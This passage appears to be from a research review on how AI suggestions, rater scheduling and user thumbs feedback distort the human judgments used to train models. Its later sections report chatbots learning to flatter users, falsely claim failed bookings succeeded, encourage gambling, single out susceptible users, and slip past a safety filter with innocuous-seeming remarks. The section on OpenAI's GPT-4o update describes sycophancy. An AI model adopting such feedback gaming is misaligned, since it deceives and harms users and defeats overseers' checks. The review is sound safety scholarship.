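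*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, this fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones. "Roughly halved" therefore describes only the most experienced group. These figures compare bad advice with good advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done with no advice.

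A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include that comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 63% of the time without the markings and 23% of the time with them. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both cases. Each group contributed only 30 ratings of these scans, but the result suggests that bad advice can be worse than none for people still learning a task.

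A wrong suggestion may also affect how closely people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists typically found 39% of cancers when the AI wrongly indicated none, down from 71%. They also spent less time on those cases.

### Evidence without a verdict

A developer could show raters what the machine has found without showing what it has concluded. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using an AI fact-checker for sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot. On 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3%. The researchers therefore let the AI rate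 the other sentences and looked for the best way to help people with these 280.

The study compared ten groups of about 70 people. One group worked without the fact-checker, and the others saw different parts of its output: search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores.

People who saw only the search results and quotations, without the AI's verdict, did better than the unaided group on sentences where that verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%). They did no worse where it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%, not a significant difference). People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% where the AI was right, but did significantly worse than the unaided group where it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also misled people. A verdict on its own helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, though the harm wasn't significant.

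People who saw only the evidence therefore judged more independently of the AI's mistakes, but not completely so, because the AI had chosen which quotations to show. A system that chose one-sided quotations could mislead people without stating a conclusion. The quotations may also have been sound in many cases where the AI's verdict was wrong.

The benefit didn't last, either. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then, people working without help rated 82.7% of all the sentences correctly. On the 280 difficult sentences, showing raters the evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy, and showing them the full output with verdict and confidence significantly reduced it. A developer who tests an aid on new raters may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

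People can accept an AI's wrong verdict even when the evidence is easy to check. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with the evidence a click away, and asked whether they would use each verdict or do more research. People said they relied on the evidence more than on anything else, yet they used 35.7% of the wrong verdicts. Of those who saw no explanation of the verdict, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57% of those who saw one, depending on the kind of explanation. Those who saw an explanation were not significantly more likely to accept a wrong verdict. Everyone saw the verdicts, so the study can't show whether withholding them would have helped.

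### When the system confirms itself

The case for help is strongest when a question has a right answer that raters often miss. When Jain and colleagues combined the AI's confident ratings with the majority votes of people who had seen the evidence, accuracy rose to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% with unaided people and 87.7% with the AI alone. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people could take part more than once. Still, a developer who refuses to help raters will train on errors that nobody noticed, and some systems may learn to produce answers that mislead unaided evaluators.

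Showing raters a model's suggestions is riskier when a question has several reasonable answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotations from community conversations, including some about vaccine decisions during the pandemic. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some people worked alone. Others saw a language model's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options on the form.

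People didn't work faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident. They also adopted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. When the researchers evaluated the same language model with the new labels, it scored significantly higher than before.

Suggesting a label to raters can change which label wins a majority vote. Suppose a quarter of raters accept whatever label the system suggests, and the rest judge for themselves. If 40% of raters would choose a label unaided, it loses the vote. If the system suggests it, the label gets the 25% who always accept and 40% of the remaining 75%, which makes 55%, so it wins. Under these assumptions, a suggested label wins whenever more than a third of raters would have chosen it anyway. A system trained on the results will learn to suggest the same label again. If the label is wrong, collecting new judgments,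 which usually helps correct a system's errors, would reinforce this one.

Raters can have good reason to defer. If a fact-checker is right 88% of the time and a rater is right 75% of the time, deferring will usually make that rater more accurate. But the developer already has the fact-checker's answer, so a rater who defers tells the developer nothing new. Showing raters the answer can therefore make individual raters more accurate and still make their ratings less useful.

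### Which changes would improve the design

The five questions identify different faults in these designs, and no single change fixes them all.

Raters may know that a machine made a suggestion but not what the developer does if they leave it unchanged. A form could tell them, "If you don't change this level, we will record it as your answer." Labelling a suggestion as AI-generated may not achieve much alone. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people found the suggestions about equally helpful with and without the label.

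A preselected level is easy to change, but having to type a correction makes disagreeing harder than agreeing. If the extra work is appreciable, the design is no longer just a nudge by Hausman and Welch's definition. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the figures and another correct them. A developer could also ask people who accept a figure to click on the cell it came from, so that accepting takes some effort too.

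Asking raters for their own answer before showing them the machine's suggestion makes its influence easier to undo, because the developer can keep the first answer and train on that if the suggestion turns out to be bad. The second answer may still be worth having. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them after seeing an AI's output. They changed ratings about as often because the AI's output had drawn their attention to something they had missed as because they trusted it more than themselves. A developer who keeps both answers and asks raters why they differ can tell whether a rater corrected a mistake or just deferred to the AI.

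Showing evidence instead of a verdict gives raters something to reason about. This works for facts, but there may be no comparable evidence about whether someone loves action films, apart from their own past choices. For preferences, it would be better to leave nothing selected. The form could show the five levels with an "I don't know" option and reveal the system's inference only after the person has answered. This would take people longer, and more of them might skip the question. A developer unsure whether it is worth the trouble could preselect a level for a random half of the participants and compare the two groups' answers.

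Suggestions can serve users by helping raters catch mistakes, but they can also serve the developer by making the system look more accurate than it is. Many raters would object to the second use if they knew about it. The best safeguard is to give a random sample of items to people who see no suggestions and to measure the system only against their answers. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend something similar for medical AI, including random checks of cases that the AI judge hasn't flagged. Comparing the unassisted answers with the assisted ones would also show how much the suggestions changed people's ratings.

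## Choosing who is asked about what

Even when raters see no suggestions from a machine, someone has to decide which items each rater judges. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) examines how far an organiser could steer a model with that decision alone. In the study, every rater answers truthfully, nobody edits the answers, and the training procedure stays the same.

### Alice, Bob and a schedule that looks fair

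Suppose an organisation wants a model to predict how its community would judge the safety of a chatbot's replies. It has one reply about health and one about politics, and Alice and Bob each have time to judge one. Going by their past judgments, Alice is more likely than Bob to call a health reply unsafe, and Bob is more likely than Alice to call a political reply unsafe. Alice was going to judge the political reply and Bob the health reply. If the organisation swaps them, both replies become more likely to be judged unsafe.

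Suppose Alice calls 60% of health replies unsafe but only 20% of political ones, and Bob does the reverse. If Alice judges a political reply and Bob a health reply, the organiser can expect 0.4 unsafe verdicts. Swapping their assignments raises that to 1.2. Each person still judges one reply, and each reply still has one judge. If Alice and Bob belong to the same demographic group, the demographic mix of judges is also unchanged, so an auditor who counted participation would not detect the swap.

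Liu and colleagues imposed the same limits on a larger scale. They fixed each person's workload, each item's number of judges and, for chatbot replies, the number of judges from each demographic group. This rules out cruder methods, such as giving strict people more work. To see what remains, it helps to split a predicted judgment into three parts:

predicted judgment = the person's general strictness + the item's general riskiness + the person's particular reaction to that item

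Every permitted schedule uses each person and each item the same number of times, so the first two parts always add up to the same total. If Alice were 30 points stricter than Bob about everything, swapping them would not change the total. The organiser can exploit only the third part, and doing so requires knowing what each person is strict about.

The researchers' program estimated this from past judgments. It predicted how people in general would judge an item, then adjusted the prediction for each person based on how their judgments of similar items had differed from such predictions. It chose the permitted schedule with the highest or lowest predicted total, and only then looked up the real judgments. The researchers then trained a model on the items and their average judgments, without including who had judged each item.

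### What the models learned

The experiments used existing datasets in which many people had judged the same items. The researchers simulated limited time by using only some of each person's judgments. For chatbot safety, they used two sets of conversations, one judged by 104 people and the other by 144, and divided the first set in two ways. They compared models trained on a schedule meant to raise unsafe verdicts with models trained on six ordinary schedules, generated by a random rule that used no judgments.

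| Design | Each person judged | Change in share of replies flagged unsafe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split, 104 people | 3 of 104 items | +63.1 points | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Second split, same people | 3 of 104 items | +5.0 points | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| Smaller design, 144 people | 3 of 144 items | +8.9 points | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger design, same 144 people | 9 of 432 items | +6.1 points | −2.6 to 14.1 |

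The 63-point rise came from a much smaller change in the training data. In the first split, unsafe verdicts made up about 35% of judgments under the ordinary schedules and 44% under the steered one. The model flags a reply when it puts the chance of an unsafe verdict above 50%, so many replies were probably just below that threshold. In the second split, the share rose by nearly as much, from 31% to 38%, but few replies crossed the threshold.

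The steered model in the first split caught 95% of the unsafe replies but also flagged 66% of the safe ones. It ranked replies from safest to least safe about as well as the ordinary models did. Steering made the ranking worse in both designs with 144 people.

Two further splits of the 104-person data gave rises of 59 and 45 points over four ordinary schedules, so the effect wasn't peculiar to the first split. Steering in the other direction often had little effect because the ordinary models already flagged almost nothing.

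Ordinary schedules also produced models that differed from one another, which makes some of these results hard to interpret. In an earlier comparison on the first split, two schedules that ignored past judgments produced models that flagged 0% and 31% of replies. In the larger design, the steered model flagged 5.5 percentage points fewer replies than the average for the first two ordinary schedules, but 6.1 points more than the average for six others. Nearly all of that reversal came from changing the comparison schedules. Models trained on those six schedules disagreed with one another on 13% of replies, so the larger design is weak evidence of steering.

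The evidence is better for the first split and the smaller design, where models trained on the six ordinary schedules disagreed on only 5.5% and 1.5% of replies. The second split is borderline, since its interval includes zero when calculated another way. All the intervals treat the group of raters as fixed, so they don't show how easily an organiser could steer a model trained on a different community's judgments.

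### Driving clips and swapped histories

The results for road hazards were more consistent. 48 people had rated how hazardous short driving clips looked. Each simulated schedule used 18 ratings from each person, which gave three ratings for each of the 288 training clips, and had no demographic quotas. Compared with four ordinary schedules, schedules designed to steer the model upwards raised its scores by 3.6 points out of 100, and those designed to steer it downwards lowered them by 3.5.

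These shifts changed how many clips the models marked as highly hazardous. The ordinary models marked about 16%, the model steered upwards marked 28%, and the one steered downwards marked 6%. The model steered downwards missed 86% of the clips that people had rated as highly hazardous, compared with 66% for the ordinary models.

To check that personal histories caused the effect, the researchers repeated the procedure after giving each person someone else's history. The people chosen still supplied their own ratings. Compared with this control, using the correct histories moved scores 4.8 points up or 4.2 points down. In the first chatbot split, swapping the histories reduced the share of flagged replies from 72% to about 1%.

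A narrower control left each person with their own history but shuffled which past clip each unusual rating belonged to. The histories still showed how strict each person was, but no longer what they were strict about. The 7.0-point gap between the models steered up and those steered down disappeared, as we would expect from the example of Alice and Bob.

Steering also needed many past ratings from each person. The gap was 2.3 points with 16 past ratings per person, 4.9 with 64, and 7.0 with all 288. With 16, the correct histories did not work detectably better than swapped ones. In the full version, the program used 13,824 old ratings to decide how to collect 864 new ones. A company that hires strangers for an afternoon couldn't do this, but one that employs the same raters for months might, and so might a learning system that chooses whom to ask. Nobody has yet tried it with people rating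 in real time, and someone who received only health replies all day might become stricter or more lenient.

### Who is wronged

If an auditor asked the five questions about Alice alone, the scheme would seem almost harmless. She has no pressure to resist and no change to undo, she judges the reply by her own reasons, and she is no worse off. She doesn't know why she received a health reply, but telling her wouldn't help much, because the organiser wants her honest answer and she could frustrate the plan only by lying or refusing to take part.

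*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) distinguishes psychological manipulation, which works on a person's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes the person's circumstances. Gerrymandering, in which a party redraws electoral districts to its own advantage, is situational and doesn't need to change anyone's vote. Noggle suggests that such tactics may be better described as a power grab, the use of an administrative task to gain power that the task was never meant to confer. Assigning raters to items is also an administrative task and could be misused in the same way.

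On this reading, the organiser wrongs the community whose views the model is supposed to represent, rather than manipulating Alice or Bob. Whether there is a wrong then depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* points out that OpenAI's researchers openly said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and that they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with them. No community could complain that OpenAI had misrepresented it. But if the raters' answers are supposed to be evidence of what a community thinks, or if the raters have authority to decide on its behalf, a steered schedule defeats that purpose. The paper calls a public account of the rating process that doesn't match the actual process "misattribution", and warns that it can make responsibility for a system's harms seem to pass from the company to its raters.

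The other reading is that the organiser has manipulated the procedure, so the tests should cover the whole procedure. *Manipulative Elicitation* (Dey, 2017) uses "manipulation" in this sense for elections where the organiser collects only part of each voter's ranking. Suppose nine of ten voters put X first and one puts W first. An organiser who knows this asks each voter only how W compares with the candidates they like less. Every recorded answer is true, and none puts anyone ahead of W. Because the rankings are incomplete, the voting rule that Dey studies works out the most votes by which each candidate could trail the winner, and elects the candidate for whom that number is smallest. W could trail by at most nine votes, because one voter is known to put W first. Every other candidate could trail by all ten, so W is elected.

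One defence of the organiser is that no schedule is neutral. According to Noggle, the political scientist William Riker defended the chair of a flying club who had arranged a series of votes to get the aeroplanes he wanted. Different voting procedures would have given different results, so Riker thought that the club had no single preference for the chair to override, and that the chair "could not have constructed an outcome-neutral agenda". Noggle replies that even if there is no uniquely correct way to draw electoral districts, some ways are less legitimate than others.

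A proof by Liu and colleagues is a stronger reply, because it covers groups that do have a clear preference. In its smallest case, 27 people rank three options, and the group prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each by 15 votes to 12. Each person answers one comparison, and each comparison gets nine answers. One way of assigning people to comparisons produces a 7 to 2 majority for the group's view on all three, and another produces a 6 to 3 majority against it on all three. The organiser has to know everyone's ranking, and the manipulation works only if enough people disagree with the majority. If only four of the 27 disagreed, they could never outvote the other five people answering the same comparison.

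An organiser can also have an innocent reason for using past answers to decide whom to ask. *Vote Elicitation*, a paper on settling elections with fewer questions, recommends it to save effort. An organiser who could tell which people support the eventual winner would need to ask only them. This does no harm in a simple majority vote, because once more than half of all voters have backed a candidate, the rest can't change the result. In a training set, however, the three people who judge an item represent everyone who wasn't asked.

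The first reading is right that nobody has manipulated Alice or Bob, but an audit that stopped there would approve the scheme. Auditors should therefore ask the five questions about the community too:

- Can its members find out how the organiser made the schedule and which past judgments the organiser had seen?
- Can they object before training begins?
- Can anyone repair the data afterwards? Deleting judgments won't be enough, since the ones that would have balanced the data were never collected.
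- Did Alice get the health reply because she knows about health, or because of the answer the organiser expected from her?
- Does the schedule serve the community or the organiser?

Disclosure alone wouldn't fix a bad answer to the last two questions. As Noggle says of gerrymandering, if the practice is manipulative in itself, doing it openly doesn't change that. The same questions apply to other decisions about whose answers count, such as filtering out the inconsistent raters that Ghafouri and colleagues identified.

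### Taking some of the choice away

Liu and colleagues tested a safeguard that limits the organiser's choices. For the driving clips, they fixed half of the 864 pairings of person and clip by a rule that ignored judgments, and let the organiser arrange the rest. Each person's workload stayed the same, and each clip still had three judges. The gap between the models steered up and those steered down fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, and with a different image model it fell from 9.0 to 3.5. Fixing half the pairings therefore removed about 60% of the gap, perhaps because each fixed pairing also takes up one of a person's assignments and one of a clip's three places for judges, which limits how the organiser can arrange the rest.

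For chatbot safety, they calculated how much this rule would restrict an organiser who knew every answer in advance, but they didn't train models under it. In the first split, such an organiser could vary the share of unsafe verdicts by almost 100 percentage points if free to choose every pairing, and by about 50 if half the pairings were fixed.

A second safeguard worked only on the driving clips. The researchers sorted the clips into four groups by visual similarity and fixed how many each person judged from each group. The gap was 5.0 points, compared with 6.5 to 7.4 with control groups of the same sizes that ignored similarity. On chatbot replies, similar quotas had no detectable benefit on the main measure, and in the second split, the gap in the share of flagged replies was 24 points wider than with the control groups. Quotas help only if the groups match what people disagree about.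 If Alice is strict about health but replies are grouped by length, the organiser can still send her all the health replies.

The researchers also tried correcting the finished models with a separate set of ratings. Shifting each driving model's scores so that their average matched that of the ratings largely removed the overall difference in scores. But the model steered upwards still marked 5.6 percentage points more of the clips as highly hazardous than the ordinary models did, and the one steered downwards marked 3.8 points fewer. A correction that also stretched or compressed the scores left no significant difference. Both corrections require ratings that the organiser hasn't steered.

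Using more judges per clip reduces accidental differences between schedules, but an organiser who knows people's histories keeps nearly as much influence. With six judges per clip instead of three, the ordinary models disagreed with one another on 3.9% of clips, down from 7.5%, but the gap between the steered models fell only from 7.0 points to 6.3.

There are precedents for restricting the organiser. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, randomised who reviews which scientific paper. Dey proposes requiring a minimum number of voters to compare each pair of candidates. This makes working out how to rig the questions NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every large case. The requirement makes rigging harder but doesn't prevent it.

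Randomness protects the community only if the organiser can't keep drawing until a convenient schedule comes up. An organiser with access to raters' past judgments could generate a thousand random schedules, pick the one predicted to produce the most unsafe verdicts, and truthfully say that a random rule had produced it. To prevent this, the organisation could commit beforehand to using random numbers from a source it doesn't control, such as next week's lottery draw. It could also keep past judgments away from whoever makes the schedule. That person may need to know who is available and who has medical training, but doesn't need to know how strictly each rater judged last month's replies.

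## Chatbots trained on users' thumbs up and thumbs down

Ordinary users who rate a chatbot's responses have no assigned tasks. They talk about whatever they like and occasionally click thumbs up or thumbs down. In April 2025, OpenAI gave these ratings a larger role in training ChatGPT, then withdrew the updated model within days.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter people and also please them by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The release finished on Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they started restoring the previous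 version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI called this sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues use the word to mean agreeing with a user's false belief, but a model can also be sycophantic about a user's plan, grudge or mood, where there may be no right answer to check its response against.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

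A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, and the flattering answer scores 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 10%, the candid answer wins by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. If the primary signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, even if raters judge both answers as they did before.

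Training on thumbs up and thumbs down is a possible but unproven cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had "likely" amplified the shift, but its account does not compare the same update with and without the thumbs data. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory generally did so.

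Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, as did those of an A/B test comparing the new model with the existing one among a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it followed the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

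The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same signal as the training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use. If users tend to favor flattering replies, a model that has learned to flatter will also do well on a test based on their ratings and choices.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

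### The same loop with simulated users

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its experience can't show what thumbs do by themselves. Williams and colleagues had already built a small version of the loop in which user feedback was the only thing that counted. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small public model that had already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot talks with simulated users, each with a different problem or request.
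2. Another language model, playing the user, rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Training makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.

The training method suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it doesn't need pairs of answers to the same question, and a user normally sees and rates one reply. The researchers ran the training loop in four settings until the ratings stopped rising.

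| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal problems**, such as gambling, drinking or violence | Support for what the user already wanted to do | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| **Bookings** for flights, hotels, restaurants and events, using a tool that failed | Any reply that didn't mention the error, which the user couldn't see | To say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of it, or to carry on as though nothing had gone wrong |
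| **Advice** for someone unsure whether to try something harmful | The user going ahead, enjoying it and rating later replies more highly | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| **Political questions** | Agreement with the opinion that the question implied | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory closely.

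The original model had behaved almost entirely well, except in some of the advice it gave. The training method relies on chance variation between replies, which each round of ratings reinforces, and has no way to search for bad behaviour. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same happened with models from another family, Gemma 2, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the original model.

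### Finding the susceptible few

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for bookings, where nobody can see the error, but not for personal problems, because many people who ask for help would rather hear a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users with personal problems reward sound advice and only some reward encouragement. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, and the profiles of those who rewarded encouragement included hints that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

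Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. The other 98% never see the encouragement, so they have no reason to complain about it. Suppose most users rate sound advice 8 out of 10 and encouragement 2, while susceptible users rate sound advice 3 and encouragement 9. The average rating would be 7.90 if everyone got sound advice and 2.14 if everyone got encouragement. If the 98% got sound advice and the 2% got encouragement, it would be 8.02, so a company watching the average would see satisfaction rise by about a tenth of a point compared with giving everyone sound advice.

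The chatbot also learned to target susceptible users when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the profiles differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful. When both groups had the same profiles and opening messages, the chatbot could tell them apart only by the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

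### Why the safeguards disappointed

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into every round, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so it made a harmful model look safer.

Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. Training on the simulated thumbs often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the differences disappeared. The public tests didn't contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

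The researchers also tried four versions of a filter, in which a second AI model read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. For personal problems and political questions, the filter removed most of the plainly bad conversations, but the chatbot could still learn to behave badly from the remaining borderline ones. For bookings and advice, the filter missed much of the harmful behaviour.

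The booking filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The judge could see the error and had instructions that hiding one from the user was deceptive, but a remark about the weather looks like ordinary conversation. A filter is in effect a second rater, so training favors any response that both the user and the filter accept.

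### How far simulated users can be trusted

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this were unrealistic. Booking tools don't fail every time, and people who take up a harmful habit don't reliably enjoy it and rate their chatbot more highly. The researchers didn't try the loop on real people because it would have been expensive, and hard to justify with subjects such as drug use and violence. They wanted to find out whether the behaviour could emerge rather than how often it does.

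In three of the four settings, the same small model played both the chatbot and the user, so some of the tricks may work better on that model than on a person. The researchers had also instructed the susceptible users to reward the wrong things. The experiments are therefore good evidence that training will find such a weakness even if only a small minority of users have it, but they don't show how many people do.

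### Hearts, thumbs and real people

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. Meta's chatbot lets people put a heart on a message. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They made three versions of the chatbot, each with a different weight on the reward model for hearts, and each version answered at least a million messages from the public.

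| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The trained chatbots were more cheerful, but some of the increase probably came from people often giving a heart as they leave. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbots trained on hearts said goodbye more often, and one answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

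This is a harmless kind of feedback gaming with real people. The reward model for hearts had a less harmless bias. It sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom like being refused. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract this. They didn't report testing whether the chatbot had started to deceive people or give them worse advice about their lives.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chatbots in commercial use, reports similar problems with these ratings. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. They also tended to reward the final answer and not the chatbot's earlier questions about what they wanted, so a model trained to predict thumbs scored a long answer higher than a useful question. The developers concluded that such models were unsuitable for training the chatbot directly and used them only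 to help rank candidate replies.

The most worrying evidence comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations for signs that a user might end up with distorted beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than average.

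Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who acted on a false belief that Claude had confirmed kept believing it, so asking them again later wouldn't necessarily produce a more critical rating.

These are correlations, and they come only from people who chose to give ratings. The conversations were often about relationships and other personal matters, and people may have been grateful for the company or sympathy. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may want to defer to someone. Training on thumbs would have rewarded the behaviour, but the data don't show that such training caused it.

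A live experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gives better evidence about cause. Participants who talked with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. They also rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Agreement can therefore change how people see their own situation while also earning better ratings, and a company that looked only at the ratings would want more of it.

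None of these studies repeated Williams and colleagues' full experiment with real users, but together they make parts of it more credible. Training a system on people's real reactions does teach it tricks for getting those reactions, and users do reward some conversations that may be bad for them. It is still unknown how readily a chatbot trained on real users' thumbs up and thumbs down would learn to lie to users or single out vulnerable ones.

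### What separates pleasing from manipulating

Few people would call it manipulation when a chatbot games its feedback by saying "have a wonderful day" to get a heart. The user knows what a pleasantry is and loses nothing by receiving one. If the company explained that people give more hearts to friendly goodbyes, most users wouldn't mind. The same goes for encouraging a user who asks for it before a job interview.

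A chatbot's agreement is a more serious problem when the user treats it as a second opinion. Suppose a woman is 50% sure that her brother has treated her unfairly, and she describes the quarrel to a chatbot that she believes agrees with 90% of people who are right and 30% of people who are wrong. If it agrees with her, she reasons correctly in becoming 75% sure, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. But if the chatbot actually agrees with everyone, her belief about it is false, its agreement is no evidence, and she should still be 50% sure.

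When a user tells a chatbot about a dispute with her brother and it takes her side, the main fault is a lack of transparency. She can see that the chatbot agrees with her but not that it would have agreed with her brother too. She could find out by telling the story from his side, so the influence is fairly easy to resist for anyone who thinks of doing that. If she knew the chatbot would agree with either of them and still wanted to hear that she was right, it would only be pleasing her, though that might still be bad for her.

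Hiding a failed booking is more clearly wrong. The chatbot gives the user a false belief about a fact, which the user could not detect with ordinary care. This is deception, like the hidden error message that Lang and colleagues describe, and it would be wrong even if the user had asked for a pleasant experience. The user can correct the rating after discovering that there is no ticket, but may not discover this until they are at the airport.

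The chatbot's remark about the weather in New York is harder to classify, because the weather may really be bad and the user can ignore the remark. It is objectionable because the user takes it as advice about the trip, while the chatbot makes it so that the user will cancel and not notice that a tool is broken. A check for false statements would miss this problem, since the remark can be true and still hide its purpose and serve ends other than the user's.

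A chatbot can also change a user's decision without saying anything false, by leaving out risks. The person deciding whether to try online gambling is in the same position as Hansen and Jespersen's patient, whose doctor frames the risks of a treatment. This kind of influence does worst on reversibility, because a user who can easily delete a thumbs up may not be able to get rid of a gambling habit or a debt.

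The ratings in these cases can all be sincere, but they go wrong at different points. The sister likes being agreed with. The traveller would withdraw the rating after seeing the log. The gambler may be enjoying the first week and have no reason to withdraw the rating yet. A developer would need to check for the sister's problem by presenting the same quarrel from both sides. A general test for sycophancy would cover only that case, so the developer would also need to compare what the chatbot says with what its tools did, and have someone who knows the subject list the risks that an answer should mention.

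### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Several accounts of manipulation require intent. An influential definition by Daniel Susser and colleagues treats manipulation as both intentional and covert. On Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to trick someone into a mistaken belief, desire or emotion. OpenAI said that it hadn't intended the behaviour of its April model, and most philosophers doubt that such models intend anything. If both are right, these accounts would not count either the company or the model as a manipulator.

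Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the possible definitions by four features:

- **Incentive:** the behaviour increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This says nothing about whether it has a mind.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
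- **Harm:** on one proposed definition, the person would have been better off without the influence.

The false claim about a booking clearly has an incentive behind it, and it is covert and usually harmful. Whether it is intentional is less clear, and Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including intent in a definition of manipulation and leaving it out. There is no agreed way to measure intent in an AI system, so a definition that requires it may be impossible to apply. A definition without it would count a system as manipulative even if it did something covert and harmful only once, by chance, while trying out different behaviours.

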